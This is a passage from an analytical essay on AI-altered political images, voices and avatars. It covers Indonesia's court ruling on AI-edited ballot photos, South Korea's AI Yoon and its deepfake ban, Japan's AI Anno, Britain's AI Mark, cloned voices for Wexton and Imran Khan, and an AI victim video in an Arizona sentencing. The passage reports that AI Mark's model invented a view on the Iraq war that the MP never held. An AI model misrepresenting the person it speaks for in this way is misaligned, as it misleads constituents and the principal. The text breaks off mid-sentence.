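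The Court rejected the claim in August 2019. Justice Suhartoyo said, "It is hard to measure the relevance of a candidate's photo" to the chance of winning, because voters have their own preferences and keep their choices private. The Court also held that Farouk was alleging an administrative violation, which was a matter for the Elections Supervisory Agency (Bawaslu). Farouk's lawyers had gone to Bawaslu's provincial office, but not until five days after the commission announced the final tally, and nobody had complained about the photograph before Evi won.

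Hardly any complaint could meet the standard that Suhartoyo described. Farouk would have had to show that the picture made people like Evi more and that enough of them switched their votes to change the result. Researchers could have helped with the first part by showing some residents of the province the ballot portrait and others a recent snapshot, then asking both groups to choose. But the experiment would have measured hypothetical votes, and research on faces suggests that looks sway some votes but decide few elections. By then, the only remedy left was to take away a seat that voters had given Evi, and judges have good reason to require strong proof before doing that.

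### What the petitioner asked for

Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer, petitioned Indonesia's Constitutional Court in November 2023 as a registered voter. Two of the three complaints were about officials who campaign for their relatives and outsiders who hand money to voters. The third was about *citra diri*, or self-image. The 2017 election law defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a candidate's vision, mission, programme "and/or" self-image, and it put no limits on that image. According to the Court's *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (2025), Gugum argued that candidates could exaggerate their image beyond reality and lead people to vote by mistake. Gugum accepted that a limit would restrict candidates' freedom of expression but thought it reasonable, since the purpose of a campaign is to win votes.

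In January 2024, at the hearing that the Constitutional Court of Indonesia described in *Advocate Revise Petition on Election Contestants' Personal Images* (2024), Gugum's side asked the judges to write a ban on digital manipulation into the definition of campaigning. The full decision, Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), records a longer request, with a notice as a fallback. The Court granted only part of it:

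| | What Gugum asked for | What the Court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Ballot number, pictures, voice, and pictures combined with voice | Pictures |
| Technology | Any digital manipulation, including AI | AI |
| Amount of manipulation allowed | None | Any that is not excessive |
| Age of the material | Most recent | Original and most recent |
| Fallback | A clearly readable notice | None |

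An identity label would have been the fallback. Without that option, a candidate cannot make an excessively altered portrait acceptable by admitting that AI altered it.

All nine judges signed the decision, which they announced on 2 January 2025, almost eleven months after the election that had prompted the petition.

### How the Court reasoned

The Court started from two constitutional guarantees: honest and fair elections, and everyone's right to obtain information. It held that people can choose leaders who really represent them only if they have accurate and adequate information. Candidates, though, look for technology, including AI, that gives them *daya pikat*, or allure, and an advantage over their opponents.

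The judges then cited a dictionary definition of self-image as the way people see themselves and their abilities or appearance. The Court reasoned that a portrait represents the candidate's appearance, so it should not give voters a false impression of it. The law did not address manipulated portraits, which left candidates able to use them, and the Court found that some had used pictures that no longer matched how they looked.

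The Court explained the harm of retouching with the marketing concept of brand equity, the extra value a product gets from having a well-known and well-liked name. According to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's English-language *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), excessive manipulation may raise a candidate's brand equity by increasing "voter knowledge, favorability, perceived quality, and loyalty". Voters who rely on false information make worse decisions, which harms them and the quality of democracy. The Court concluded that self-image, when it refers to pictures, must mean original, recent pictures that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated with the assistance of artificial intelligence technology".

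### Proof in 2019 and in 2025

The two rulings differ because Farouk and Gugum were asking for different things. Farouk wanted to overturn a particular election result, so it mattered whether the photograph had caused it. Gugum wanted to change a rule for future elections, and a petitioner in that kind of case may rely on a potential harm that one can reasonably expect to happen.

This explains why Gugum didn't have to identify a seat won unfairly, but not why the Court was so much more confident about the effect of pictures in general. Its reasoning on self-image cites no study and names no candidate, although it had heard two experts whom Gugum called. *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI*, a report by the national news agency ANTARA, quotes an expert who welcomed the ruling and said that most voters without a strong commitment to politics choose by the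 candidate's face. The expert also recalled complaints in 2019 and 2024 that a candidate looked too pretty on the ballot paper. The claim about faces is plausible, especially for a house whose candidates have no party label, but in 2019 the Court had thought the connection hard to measure.

A rule that doesn't require proof of effect has a practical advantage because officials can apply it before the vote, when they can still tell a candidate to bring another photograph and nobody loses a seat. They would probably have to look for problems themselves, because rivals may not complain until they have lost.

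### "Excessively"

The Court doesn't define "excessively". Suppose three candidates use AI on their portraits: one removes a pimple, another narrows their jaw, and a third takes off twenty years. The requirement of a recent photograph suggests that the third portrait isn't allowed, and few people would object to the first. The second is harder to judge, and the ruling contains no test for it. The Court's view that a portrait should not give a different impression from the real person would rule out narrowing the jaw, but applied strictly it might also rule out removing the pimple. A more workable test might be whether a voter who knew only the portrait would recognise the candidate at a public meeting.

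In the same decision, the judges refused Gugum's request to extend the penalty for handing out money so that it also covered candidates who had "benefited" from somebody else's offence. They refused partly because what counts as a benefit is relative and the word could create legal uncertainty. Yet the Court chose "excessively", which is at least as relative, to remove legal uncertainty about self-image.

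### Why AI, and why pictures

Gugum's request covered digital manipulation of any kind, but the Court kept only AI and didn't explain why. A skilled retoucher with ordinary software can produce the same portrait as an AI tool, and it misleads voters just as much. On a narrow reading, the ruling might not even cover Evi's photograph if her designer used ordinary software. The word "original" might cover it, since a heavily retouched portrait is hardly original, but then the part about AI adds little except permission to use AI in moderation. Even if, as a defender of the narrower rule could say, AI made convincing retouching cheap enough for every district council candidate, that is a reason to pay more attention to AI and doesn't justify exempting manual retouching.

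The restriction to pictures is harder to defend on the Court's own reasoning. The dictionary definition covers abilities as well as appearance, and the Court repeated both words when it said that a portrait must not give a false impression. A candidate's way of speaking is better evidence of ability than a face. The judges also noted that AI can produce video, and they quoted their January 2019 ruling in another case, which kept the phrase "self-image" in the law because its meaning was very clear and covered everything candidates do to build their image.

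The Mahkamah Konstitusi gave its only explanation in a later passage, on the article of the law that lists campaign materials. It held that adding Gugum's full list, including voices, would amount to writing a new rule, and that lawmakers could consider the list when they revised the election law. Requiring original pictures looks like a new rule too, but there are practical reasons to begin with pictures. Every voter for the upper house sees the candidates' photographs in the voting booth, and an official can compare a portrait with the person's face.

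The result is roughly a parity rule for faces, with some tolerance, and no rule for anything else. The candidate from the first section, who speaks haltingly, could not use AI to look much younger on a poster, but could put a fluent cloned voice over an honest photograph. The voice is more likely than the younger face to mislead voters about what the candidate would be like in office.

### Make-up and studio light

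The argument from brand equity would also rule out make-up, studio lighting, a good tailor and a clear speech about hospitals, since all of these can make voters like a candidate more and think more highly of them. Indonesian law defines campaigning as an attempt to persuade, so becoming better liked can't be wrong in itself.

The objection therefore has to be that the picture is false. Make-up isn't false in this sense, because a candidate can also wear it to a rally, unlike a digitally narrowed jaw. Studio lighting falls in between, since the face is real but voters won't see it in person under those lights. The ruling allows make-up and lighting anyway because neither involves AI. Brazil's election rules deal with part of this problem by exempting adjustments to image and sound quality from the duty to label AI content.

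But it is unclear how much a false portrait harms voters, since a face is poor evidence of how someone will govern. The rule is probably better justified as a way to prevent an arms race in retouching. The Court touched on this when it mentioned candidates who seek an advantage over their opponents, but it based the ruling mainly on voters' right to accurate information.

### Prabowo's cartoon

Indonesia's best-known AI campaign image was an obvious cartoon of Prabowo Subianto, with chubby cheeks, used in the 2024 presidential campaign. The word that stuck was *gemoy*, slang for cute. Prabowo is a former commander of the army's special forces, and accusations of human rights abuses, which he denies, had followed him since the 1990s. The cartoon gave him a much softer image, and he won the election. It is impossible to say how much the cartoon helped, partly because his running mate was a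 son of the sitting president, Joko Widodo.

The cartoon built brand equity by making the candidate more familiar and easier to like, which is much of what the Court later worried about. But everyone could see that it was a drawing, so it gave no false information about his appearance, and the Court's reasoning on self-image never mentions it. Susser and colleagues would have little reason to object, because nothing was hidden. Noggle's account gives more grounds for concern, because affection for a drawing could turn into unearned trust in a former general. Voters who remembered the 1990s could correct for that, but many voters in 2024 were too young to remember.

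The ruling's wording might still cover the cartoon. The Indonesian text refers to *foto/gambar*, and *gambar* can mean a drawing as well as a photograph. An AI-generated cartoon is not an original picture in any ordinary sense, so a literal reading would ban a harmless caricature while allowing a cloned voice that fools voters. An election official would probably be more sensible and apply the rule only to pictures that voters could mistake for real ones. But then a campaign could use a cartoon to soften a candidate's reputation as much as it liked. A label would make no difference, because nobody was deceived about how the picture was made.

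### Applying the ruling

Indonesia has not held a nationwide election since the ruling. Voters chose a president and parliament in February 2024 and regional leaders that November, and the next general election is due in 2029. The General Elections Commission, which runs elections, and Bawaslu, which polices them, have therefore not yet had to decide what counts as excessive in a national campaign. The Court told the commission not to give "self-image" different meanings in different situations, which will be difficult because the standard depends on degree.

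They may also have trouble imposing penalties, because the Court changed a definition without adding an offence or a punishment. Taken literally, the new definition could even backfire. Campaigning now means offering voters, among other things, an original picture, so a candidate who shows them a fake one could argue that this isn't campaigning. The judges can't have intended this, since they said they were requiring candidates to use original pictures, and the earlier ruling had kept "self-image" in the law to stop candidates from campaigning in disguise. Lawmakers could fix the problem by adding an explicit ban with a penalty.

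The commission could avoid most arguments over what "excessively" means by photographing every candidate at registration, under the same light, and printing those pictures on the ballot. Campaigns could still retouch their posters, but voters would see an unretouched photograph when they vote.

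## Politicians' avatars that answer voters in South Korea, Japan and Britain

Prabowo's cartoon may have made voters fonder of him, but they couldn't ask it questions. Two years earlier, the campaign of Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative candidate for president of South Korea, had released a realistic avatar that answered voters' questions. "AI Yoon" looked and sounded like him but was considerably funnier.

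Yoon was 61, a former prosecutor new to politics, and he needed the votes of people in their twenties and thirties. Baik Kyeong-hoon, who ran the avatar team, explains in The Wall Street Journal's *These Campaigns Hope ‘Deepfake’ Candidates Help Get Out the Vote* (2022) that the campaign wanted to replace the stern image Yoon projected on television. Yoon spent two days in a studio pronouncing about 3,000 sentences as perfectly as he could while a camera captured his blinks, lip movements and expressions. DeepBrain AI, a Seoul company, used the recordings to build an avatar that could appear to say almost anything.

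The avatar's face and voice came from the recordings, but Baik's staff chose which voters' questions it answered and wrote its replies, which usually lasted 30 seconds or less. According to Inquirer's *Deepfake democracy*, a news agency report from the campaign, Baik and two colleagues in their twenties and thirties could come up with a reply in half an hour. Policy questions sometimes took half a day.

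The first version of AI Yoon answered policy questions in the candidate's serious manner, and it flopped. The team then switched to lighter questions and humour. When a voter asked whether it would save President Moon Jae-in or Yoon's main rival, Lee Jae-myung, from drowning, the avatar promised to cheer them both on from far away. It also shared its shopping list and its favourite karaoke song. By early March 2022 the campaign had posted more than 80 clips, which drew over 70,000 comments, and seven million people had visited the website where voters could question the avatar.

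The relaunch was almost an accidental experiment, because the script changed while the face, voice and software stayed the same. The campaign had also had more time to publicise the avatar, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result fits the *Question Time* study, in which the AI's advantage came from its words. AI Yoon's delivery was in some ways worse than Yoon's. The software spliced recorded speech together, so the avatar talked like a newsreader and couldn't sound excited, and even "ha ha" came out flat. It was more likeable than Yoon, but it may not have been more charismatic in the strict sense that Antonakis and colleagues use, so a parity rule that counted charismatic tactics might have passed it.

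### Fillers, posture and fruit

The avatar first appeared in December 2021, when Yoon launched his campaign committee. Nam (2021) reports that Ko Sam-seog, a professor and former broadcasting regulator, compared a candidate who campaigns through an avatar to a job applicant who skips the interview. Ko wrote that even a small company wants to see how an applicant speaks and writes. Ko also accused the party of disguising Yoon's habits, such as a rude sitting posture and too many filler words. Ko's objection is the argument from evidence for the parity rule, though Ko had served three liberal presidents and later worked for Lee's campaign. The avatar could lack filler words without any plan to deceive, because it was built from 3,000 carefully pronounced sentences that contained none.

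Lee's Democratic Party called AI Yoon fraudulent and then released an AI Lee. Its officials said theirs was different because it used real footage of Lee's comments, including pledges and slogans, whereas Yoon's avatar "purposefully hid Mr. Yoon's flaws". The first reason implies that an avatar should be faithful to the person it represents. The second is weaker, since an edited recording of Lee reciting pledges would hide his flaws too.

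Lee Jun-seok, the leader of Yoon's party, who came up with the avatar, said the human Yoon was far more interesting in casual settings. Voters who had never met Yoon casually couldn't check whether this was true. Lee Jun-seok also said Yoon was learning from the avatar, changing what he talked about and how he said it based on which clips were popular. This makes a parity rule harder to apply, because the candidate's manner may become more like the avatar's during the campaign.

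I think the exchange about fruit is more troubling than the jokes. Critics claimed that Yoon had taken improper gifts of fruit from a construction company while he was a senior prosecutor. AI Yoon answered, "I am not beholden to persimmons and melons." The campaign later had to acknowledge that Yoon had accepted some gifts. A candidate who made that joke at a press conference would face a follow-up question, but the avatar answered only the questions its writers chose, so Yoon could brush off the allegation without saying anything himself. A limit on charisma would not have stopped this, though a duty of fidelity might have if it covered misleading hints as well as false statements.

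Yoon won by less than a percentage point, and no one can say whether the avatar mattered. He had pulled ahead among voters in their twenties, but he had also targeted young men and attacked feminism, which may explain that lead. The National Election Commission, undecided in December, later allowed such avatars only if campaigns clearly identified them and spread no false information. Yoon's avatar called itself AI Yoon, but one 23-year-old student told The Wall Street Journal that he had at first mistaken it for the real Yoon. Even after learning the truth, he found it more likeable than the candidate, partly because it talked like someone his own age, and he planned to vote for Yoon.

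### From labels to a ban

After Yoon became president, some candidates from his party used an avatar of him to make videos in which he seemed to endorse them in the June 2022 local elections, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). South Korean law bars the president from campaigning, so the avatar appeared to do something Yoon could not legally do. The commission could do little because the election law had no penalty for such videos.

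In November 2023, members of a parliamentary committee first leaned towards allowing AI material with a label, and some hoped that it would make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a member from Yoon's party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and could be widely abused. The committee then moved to a ban, borrowing the 90-day period from an existing rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. The Asia Business Daily's headline was *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned*.

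Under Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, from 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if the material is hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $34,000). Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use such material if they label it as artificial.

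The article has no exception for a candidate's own avatar. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) points out that it applies whether or not the content is true, the person shown has consented or the maker has labelled it. Brazil's election rules also disregard the candidate's consent. In South Korea, a video that made the halting candidate sound fluent would be a crime in the last three months of the campaign, even if the candidate had written every word.

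The National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook that it published before the local elections of June 2026, explains what falls inside the ban:

| Material used in the last 90 days | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a candidate, labelled as AI | Yes |
| A cartoon that speaks in the candidate's recorded voice | Yes, if people could mistake the whole scene for a real one |
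| A photograph altered with an editing program's AI functions | Possibly |
| A photograph retouched by hand in Photoshop | No |
| Text, including text that an AI wrote | No |
| An avatar in a lawmaker's report on their own work | No, unless the report amounts to campaigning |
| An avatar used in a party primary, through the channels the law allows | No |
| An avatar that urges people to vote without favouring anyone | No |

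The commission's test is fairly strict because it doesn't depend on whether a careful viewer, or someone who knows about deepfakes, could spot the fake. This protects people like the student. The exception for manual retouching is much like the gap in the Indonesian ruling.

The exception for text matters more, because it lets a campaign run a chatbot that writes to voters as the candidate until polling day. The chatbot can't have a realistic face or voice, and the law against spreading false information still applies. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters used only text. The ban therefore stops scripted videos, which a candidate can easily check, but allows chatbots that generate their own replies, which are harder to check and may be more persuasive.

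Jang's argument for the ban still has some force. A ban requires no measure of charisma or baseline recording, and officials don't have to decide what counts as "excessively" altered. Open Net Korea, which campaigns for free speech, replied in its complaint to the Constitutional Court in October 2025 that the ban also covers satire, accurate reconstructions of real events and vivid explanations of a candidate's policies. It punishes even people who only share the material. Open Net added that the older offence of spreading false information was enough to deal with harmful deepfakes. The endorsement videos of 2022 count against this, since the commission apparently couldn't punish their makers. But a narrower law against false endorsements would have fixed that problem without restricting candidates' own avatars.

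### The ban in two elections

In the 2025 presidential election, the ban also applied to people outside the campaigns. In April the commission warned that supporters would break the law if they cloned a candidate's voice and posted it with an endorsement, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. In late May it filed its first complaint, against three people who ran YouTube channels. The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* says they were accused of posting images of candidates in prison uniforms and videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The commission recorded 10,510 cases of deepfake posts in that election. Police had not yet indicted anyone under the provision when Asia News Network published *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea’s presidential election* during the campaign.

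That December, a local branch of the commission fined two people 5 million won each. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes the fines as the first enforcement of the rules. The two people's offence was probably leaving out the label, since the fines were below the minimum for breaking the ban and the next election was more than five months away.

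In one of the 2026 cases, a candidate did use AI for self-promotion. Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a fake news report saying TIME magazine had chosen Park to lead the district. The commission reported Park to the police on 9 February, and Park withdrew two weeks later. The OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) lists this as the first police report against a candidate. The 90-day ban had not begun, so an honest AI label would have made the AI newsreader legal, but it wouldn't have excused the false claim about TIME.

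By 20 May the commission had asked for the deletion of 8,832 deepfake posts about the June elections, issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation. Some of the material was flattering. One image appeared to show Cho Kuk, a candidate for parliament, carrying shopping bags through a traditional market, and thousands of people saw it before it emerged that the image was AI-generated. Cho's campaign said it wasn't responsible. Officials say people often complain that the commission is interfering with posts they made simply as fans. The commission has 440 people working on false information and a detection program called Aegis, but it struggles to find what people share in private group chats.

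None of these cases involved an official avatar like AI Yoon. The ban probably deters campaigns best, because they are easy to find and have a lot to lose, while anonymous supporters keep making videos. As a result, a candidate can't release a fluent video of their own but may still benefit from one that a stranger makes.

### Answering 8,600 questions in Tokyo

Takahiro Anno, a 33-year-old software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 without party backing. *Technical Notes on "AI Anno" in the Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* describes how his avatar, "AI Anno", drew on his manifesto to answer questions day and night on a YouTube livestream and by telephone. According to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, it responded to 8,600 questions over 17 days, which is roughly one every three minutes. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, says on the transcript archive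 SayIt that the phone line used a clone of Anno's voice and was meant for older people.

Anno also used the avatar to learn voters' views from their questions and suggestions, which he called broad listening. Tang says that people could propose changes to Anno's platform, and that it placed above every other candidate's for usefulness in an independent ranking, including Governor Yuriko Koike's.

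Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. Koike, who won a third term, also had an avatar, "AI Yuriko", so the result is weak evidence of how avatars affect a campaign. According to Tang, Koike later brought Anno in as an adviser on government technology.

AI Anno was openly artificial, and people who wrote about it praised its patience more than its charm. Its main advantage over Anno was that it could answer voters at any hour. Voters could also check its answers against the manifesto, a better check than AI Yoon's audience had. But a manifesto doesn't cover everything people ask about, and on other subjects a model has to refuse or guess.

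In 2025 Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, which planned to back at least ten first-time candidates for the upper house (The Japan Times, 2025). Anno won a seat there, and in February 2026 the party won eleven seats in the lower house with nearly four million votes. Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), an admiring essay based partly on talking to Anno, describes the party's newer tools. Voters have spent about 8,000 hours with an AI Interviewer that explains a policy question, asks about their experience and challenges their thinking. A policy app collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions before the 2026 election. Team Mirai also has an app that explains bills, which the governing Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use.

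The essay presents these as the party's tools and doesn't describe any of them as a likeness of Anno. If the party has moved away from the avatar, it has kept the part that gathered opinions. It is less clear how much those opinions affect the party's positions. After reviewing the suggestions, Team Mirai kept its unpopular-sounding position against cutting the sales tax, while the major parties promised cuts. It may have acted on principle, or it may have listened politely and done what it had already planned.

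An AI that challenges people's thinking is also well placed to persuade them. Experiments with anonymous chatbots suggest that removing Anno's face wouldn't change this much. Voters who believe they are being consulted may be less on guard than voters who know they are being canvassed, so disclosing the interviewer's intent would be more useful here than disclosing that it is an AI.

### The MP whose avatar had nothing to say

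Mark Sewards, a Labour member of the British parliament, received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months in office. In August 2025 he launched "AI Mark", a voice chatbot to answer constituents when his office was closed. Neural Voice, a start-up in his constituency, built it. *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* (Min, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it mirrored his speaking style and mannerisms "with uncanny accuracy". In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards writes that he spent about two hours recording his voice and thought the result too posh and too direct. He adds that some people found it a bit angry when they asked something it couldn't answer.

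AI Mark ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and its developers added Sewards's positions, speeches and usual replies to casework questions. On launch day a reporter talked to it for an hour. It mostly repeated Labour's policies, but it chose a drag name for Sewards and wrote him a dating profile, though he is married with children. According to PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, it also said the Iraq war had damaged public trust in Labour, although Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq.

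The answer about Iraq is a more serious failure than the dating profile. Anyone can see that an MP didn't write the profile, but plenty of Labour MPs would give that answer about Iraq, so a constituent would have no reason to doubt that Sewards had said it too. The model had filled a gap in his record with a typical view from his party, which probably also happened in many of the *Question Time* answers.

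Sewards tightened the limits on the avatar, and it became dull. In *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*, Miller asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, and the avatar replied that it didn't have that information, though it would talk about Leeds United, the local football team. A PC Gamer writer got it to say that Sewards wanted more money for state schools, but it refused to give Sewards's views on education. The writer called it "an expensive email inbox". People on social media complained that it made Sewards harder to reach.

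According to Sewards, useful conversations needed looser limits, but even slightly looser ones made AI Mark more likely to write dating profiles on request. After thousands of conversations, he restricted it until it responded only to key phrases. A strict duty of fidelity may push cautious politicians towards similarly restricted personas, because a persona that says almost nothing will rarely misrepresent anyone. AI Mark would not have broken the parity rule at any stage.

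### Who answers for the avatar

Human authorship was a poor safeguard, since people wrote all of AI Yoon's replies and it still gave the most misleading picture of the politician it represented. Its writers were trying to amuse young voters, and Baik said that politically correct statements would never have got the same reaction. The other two avatars used language models that were not meant to amuse voters. The models drew on what Anno and Sewards had put on record, and problems arose when questions went beyond it.

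All three avatars had "AI" in their names, but the names left out what people most needed to know. AI Yoon's label may even have misled some voters into thinking that software trained on Yoon had picked up his sense of humour, when three staff members had written the jokes. A notice that said "Yoon's campaign team wrote this answer" would have been more informative than a notice about AI. AI Mark introduced itself as "AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley", which identified it as AI but also falsely claimed that it was an MP. American campaigns that offer text bots have the same problem with wording.

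Sewards took the most responsibility for what his avatar said. He read every transcript, partly to make sure that his office hadn't missed a constituent's question, and changed the system when it embarrassed him, so the avatar saved him no time. He could do this for thousands of conversations, most of them with curious strangers, but a presidential candidate couldn't do it for seven million visitors. Reading transcripts also catches mistakes only after a voter has heard them, so it works best when someone can then contact the voter, as an MP's office can. That isn't possible when the voter is an anonymous viewer of a livestream.

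## Voices for people who cannot speak

Yoon, Anno and Sewards could all have talked to voters themselves. In three other cases, illness, prison or death kept the principal from speaking, so any working persona was bound to be more charismatic than its principal. These three cases differ in whether the principal agreed, whose words the persona spoke, and whether listeners could take its effect on them into account.

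### A congresswoman's earlier voice

Jennifer Wexton, a Virginia Democrat in the US House, learned in 2023 that she had progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease that made her speech quieter and less clear. For some months she gave speeches through an ordinary text-to-speech app, and disability rights advocates sent her supportive messages about it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Wexton shares video debuting new AI Voice Model*.

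The app sounded robotic, and ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, offered Wexton's office a better alternative. GPB reports that her staff sent the company more than an hour of recordings of her old floor speeches and public appearances, and that a few days later it had a model of her voice as it was before the diagnosis. In July 2024 she used it to give a speech in the House marking Disability Pride Month. ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* describes this as probably the first speech given there in an AI-cloned voice. "I cried happy tears when I first heard it," she said in an interview that KERO carried.

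The clone reads out text, so Wexton decided what it said, even if her staff helped with the drafting, as they do for most members of Congress. She also clearly consented to its use. Her listeners had nearly everything they needed to allow for the voice's effect on them. She stood at a lectern in front of them and told them, in the cloned voice, that her illness had robbed her of "my ability to use my full voice" (CNN's *Wexton makes history as first member to use AI voice*), so nobody who heard her would think she still talked that way.

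The clone was much more fluent than Wexton was by then. It may even have sounded a little better than she used to, because ElevenLabs built it from speeches rather than conversation at home. But it probably gave listeners a more accurate idea of her than her unaided voice would have, since people easily mistake slow or slurred speech for slow thinking. She complained in the speech, reproduced in Blue Virginia's *Rep. Jennifer Wexton (D-VA10) Marks Disability Pride Month on House Floor*, that "too often people only see us for that disability". The core of the argument from disability is that a person's unaided voice is not a neutral baseline, because listeners draw false conclusions from it, some of which a synthetic voice can prevent.

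The argument has a limit, because some neurological illnesses affect judgement as well as speech, and voters can reasonably want to know whether a candidate has one. A candidate who used a clone of their healthy voice in radio advertisements without saying so would be hiding something many voters care about. Wexton was open about using a cloned voice, and she had already decided not to run again. Lawmakers could require candidates to announce that a voice is synthetic, but if mainly ill candidates used such voices, the announcement would in effect reveal that a candidate was ill. This would be less of a problem if healthy candidates used them too.

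### A rally from a prison cell

Imran Khan, a former cricket star and former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in jail since August 2023. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reports that prosecutors accused him of leaking classified documents, and that he said they had trumped up the charges to keep him out of the general election of 8 February 2024. The authorities weren't letting his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), hold public rallies, so it held one online on 17 December. After almost five hours of speeches by supporters, PTI played a four-minute address in Khan's cloned voice over old footage and still pictures. McKay's *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone* reports more than 4.5 million views, despite internet disruption that a monitoring group considered typical of past censorship of Khan.

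PTI says Khan sent a shorthand script out through his lawyers. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* reports that lawyers then fleshed it out, and IBTimes UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan* adds that the aim was to match his rhetorical style. The party then ran the text through ElevenLabs' software. In a post that worlab (2023) reproduces, Jibran Ilyas, who led PTI's social media work, thanked one colleague for staying up 36 hours to finish the speech, another for translations and a third for getting the notes. Several people therefore worked on Khan's text before the livestream.

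A caption appeared at intervals: "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". This is a better label than most, because viewers can tell from it that the voice is synthetic and that somebody has adapted the words. Viewers could discount the performance fairly easily, since they all knew that Khan was in jail and the voice was "stilted", according to the agency report in the Manila Bulletin (2023). The content was harder to judge. The speech accused unnamed people of kidnapping PTI members and harassing their families, and viewers had no way to tell whether that accusation came from Khan's notes or from a lawyer. PTI could have solved this by publishing the notes.

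The evidence that Khan consented also comes from his party. McKay points out that ElevenLabs normally asks users to complete a verification step, which would be difficult from a cell. Still, Khan very probably agreed, because the party kept releasing speeches in the cloned voice for weeks, and lawyers who could take a script out of prison could also have passed on a complaint.

After the vote, PTI released another speech in which the cloned voice claimed victory. Independents backed by PTI had won the most seats but not a majority. Nawaz Sharif, a rival former prime minister, had also claimed victory, and PTI accused the authorities of rigging the count. Fortune (2024) reported on the speech while it was still unclear who would govern, and in March a coalition led by Sharif's party took office. The dispute was mainly about the count, not whether Khan stood behind the speech. But staff who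 expand a prisoner's notes have to be more careful with a victory claim than with a campaign speech, because the facts change quickly, the prisoner learns them late, and supporters may take to the streets because of one sentence.

### A dead man addresses his killer

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A court threw out the first jury's guilty verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, and a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025.

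Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, describes the sentencing hearing on 1 May. Nearly 50 people had written to the judge about Pelkey, and ten spoke. His sister, Stacey Wales, spoke last and finished by playing an almost four-minute video in which Pelkey appeared to speak. Wales had written the script. Her husband and his business partner, who had made similar videos of dead executives for corporate clients, animated a photograph. The voice came from an interview Pelkey had recorded months before his death, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

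The avatar introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and continued, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It ended by saying it was going fishing.

"I loved that AI, thank you for that," Judge Todd Lang told the family, according to Good Morning America. He said they had every right to be angry, but he had "heard the forgiveness" and felt it was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes at length from the later appeal ruling, reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Good Morning America gives the prosecution's figure as nine and a half. Ten and a half years was the most Lang could impose, because prosecutors had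 alleged no aggravating factors. But he let Horcasitas serve a shorter sentence for endangerment at the same time, though prosecutors wanted the two served consecutively. Horcasitas therefore got a longer manslaughter sentence than the state had requested but less time overall.

Lang had also heard from dozens of grieving people, so the whole difference can't be credited to the video. Horcasitas's trial lawyer, Jason Lamm, believes the video's message of forgiveness lengthened the sentence, although such a message would normally favour a shorter one. Lamm says the judge found three mitigating factors and no aggravating ones, yet imposed the maximum. One explanation is that a victim's generosity makes the killing seem worse. Wales told KYMA that her goal had been "to humanize Chris" (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026).

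Lang's comments show how little the label helped. Wales told Martinson that she believed her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, but that the choice would have had to be his own, so she had the avatar say only that it believed in forgiveness. She also left out any request for a particular sentence, because she didn't know what he would have wanted. Yet Lang spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" and remarked, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He took a general belief in forgiveness to mean that Pelkey forgave Horcasitas, and he seems to have treated Wales's silence about the sentence as Pelkey's own view. He did so even though he was an experienced judge, knew he was watching an AI video, and had just seen the sister who made it.

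A more charitable reading is that Lang may have been relying on the other speakers and treating the video as an illustration, since he also said that the forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day. Wales says that he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the appeal ruling refer to it several times.

### The appeal

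Lamm filed a notice of appeal the same day. On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new one. The defence hadn't objected at the hearing, so Horcasitas had to show that the error was fundamental.

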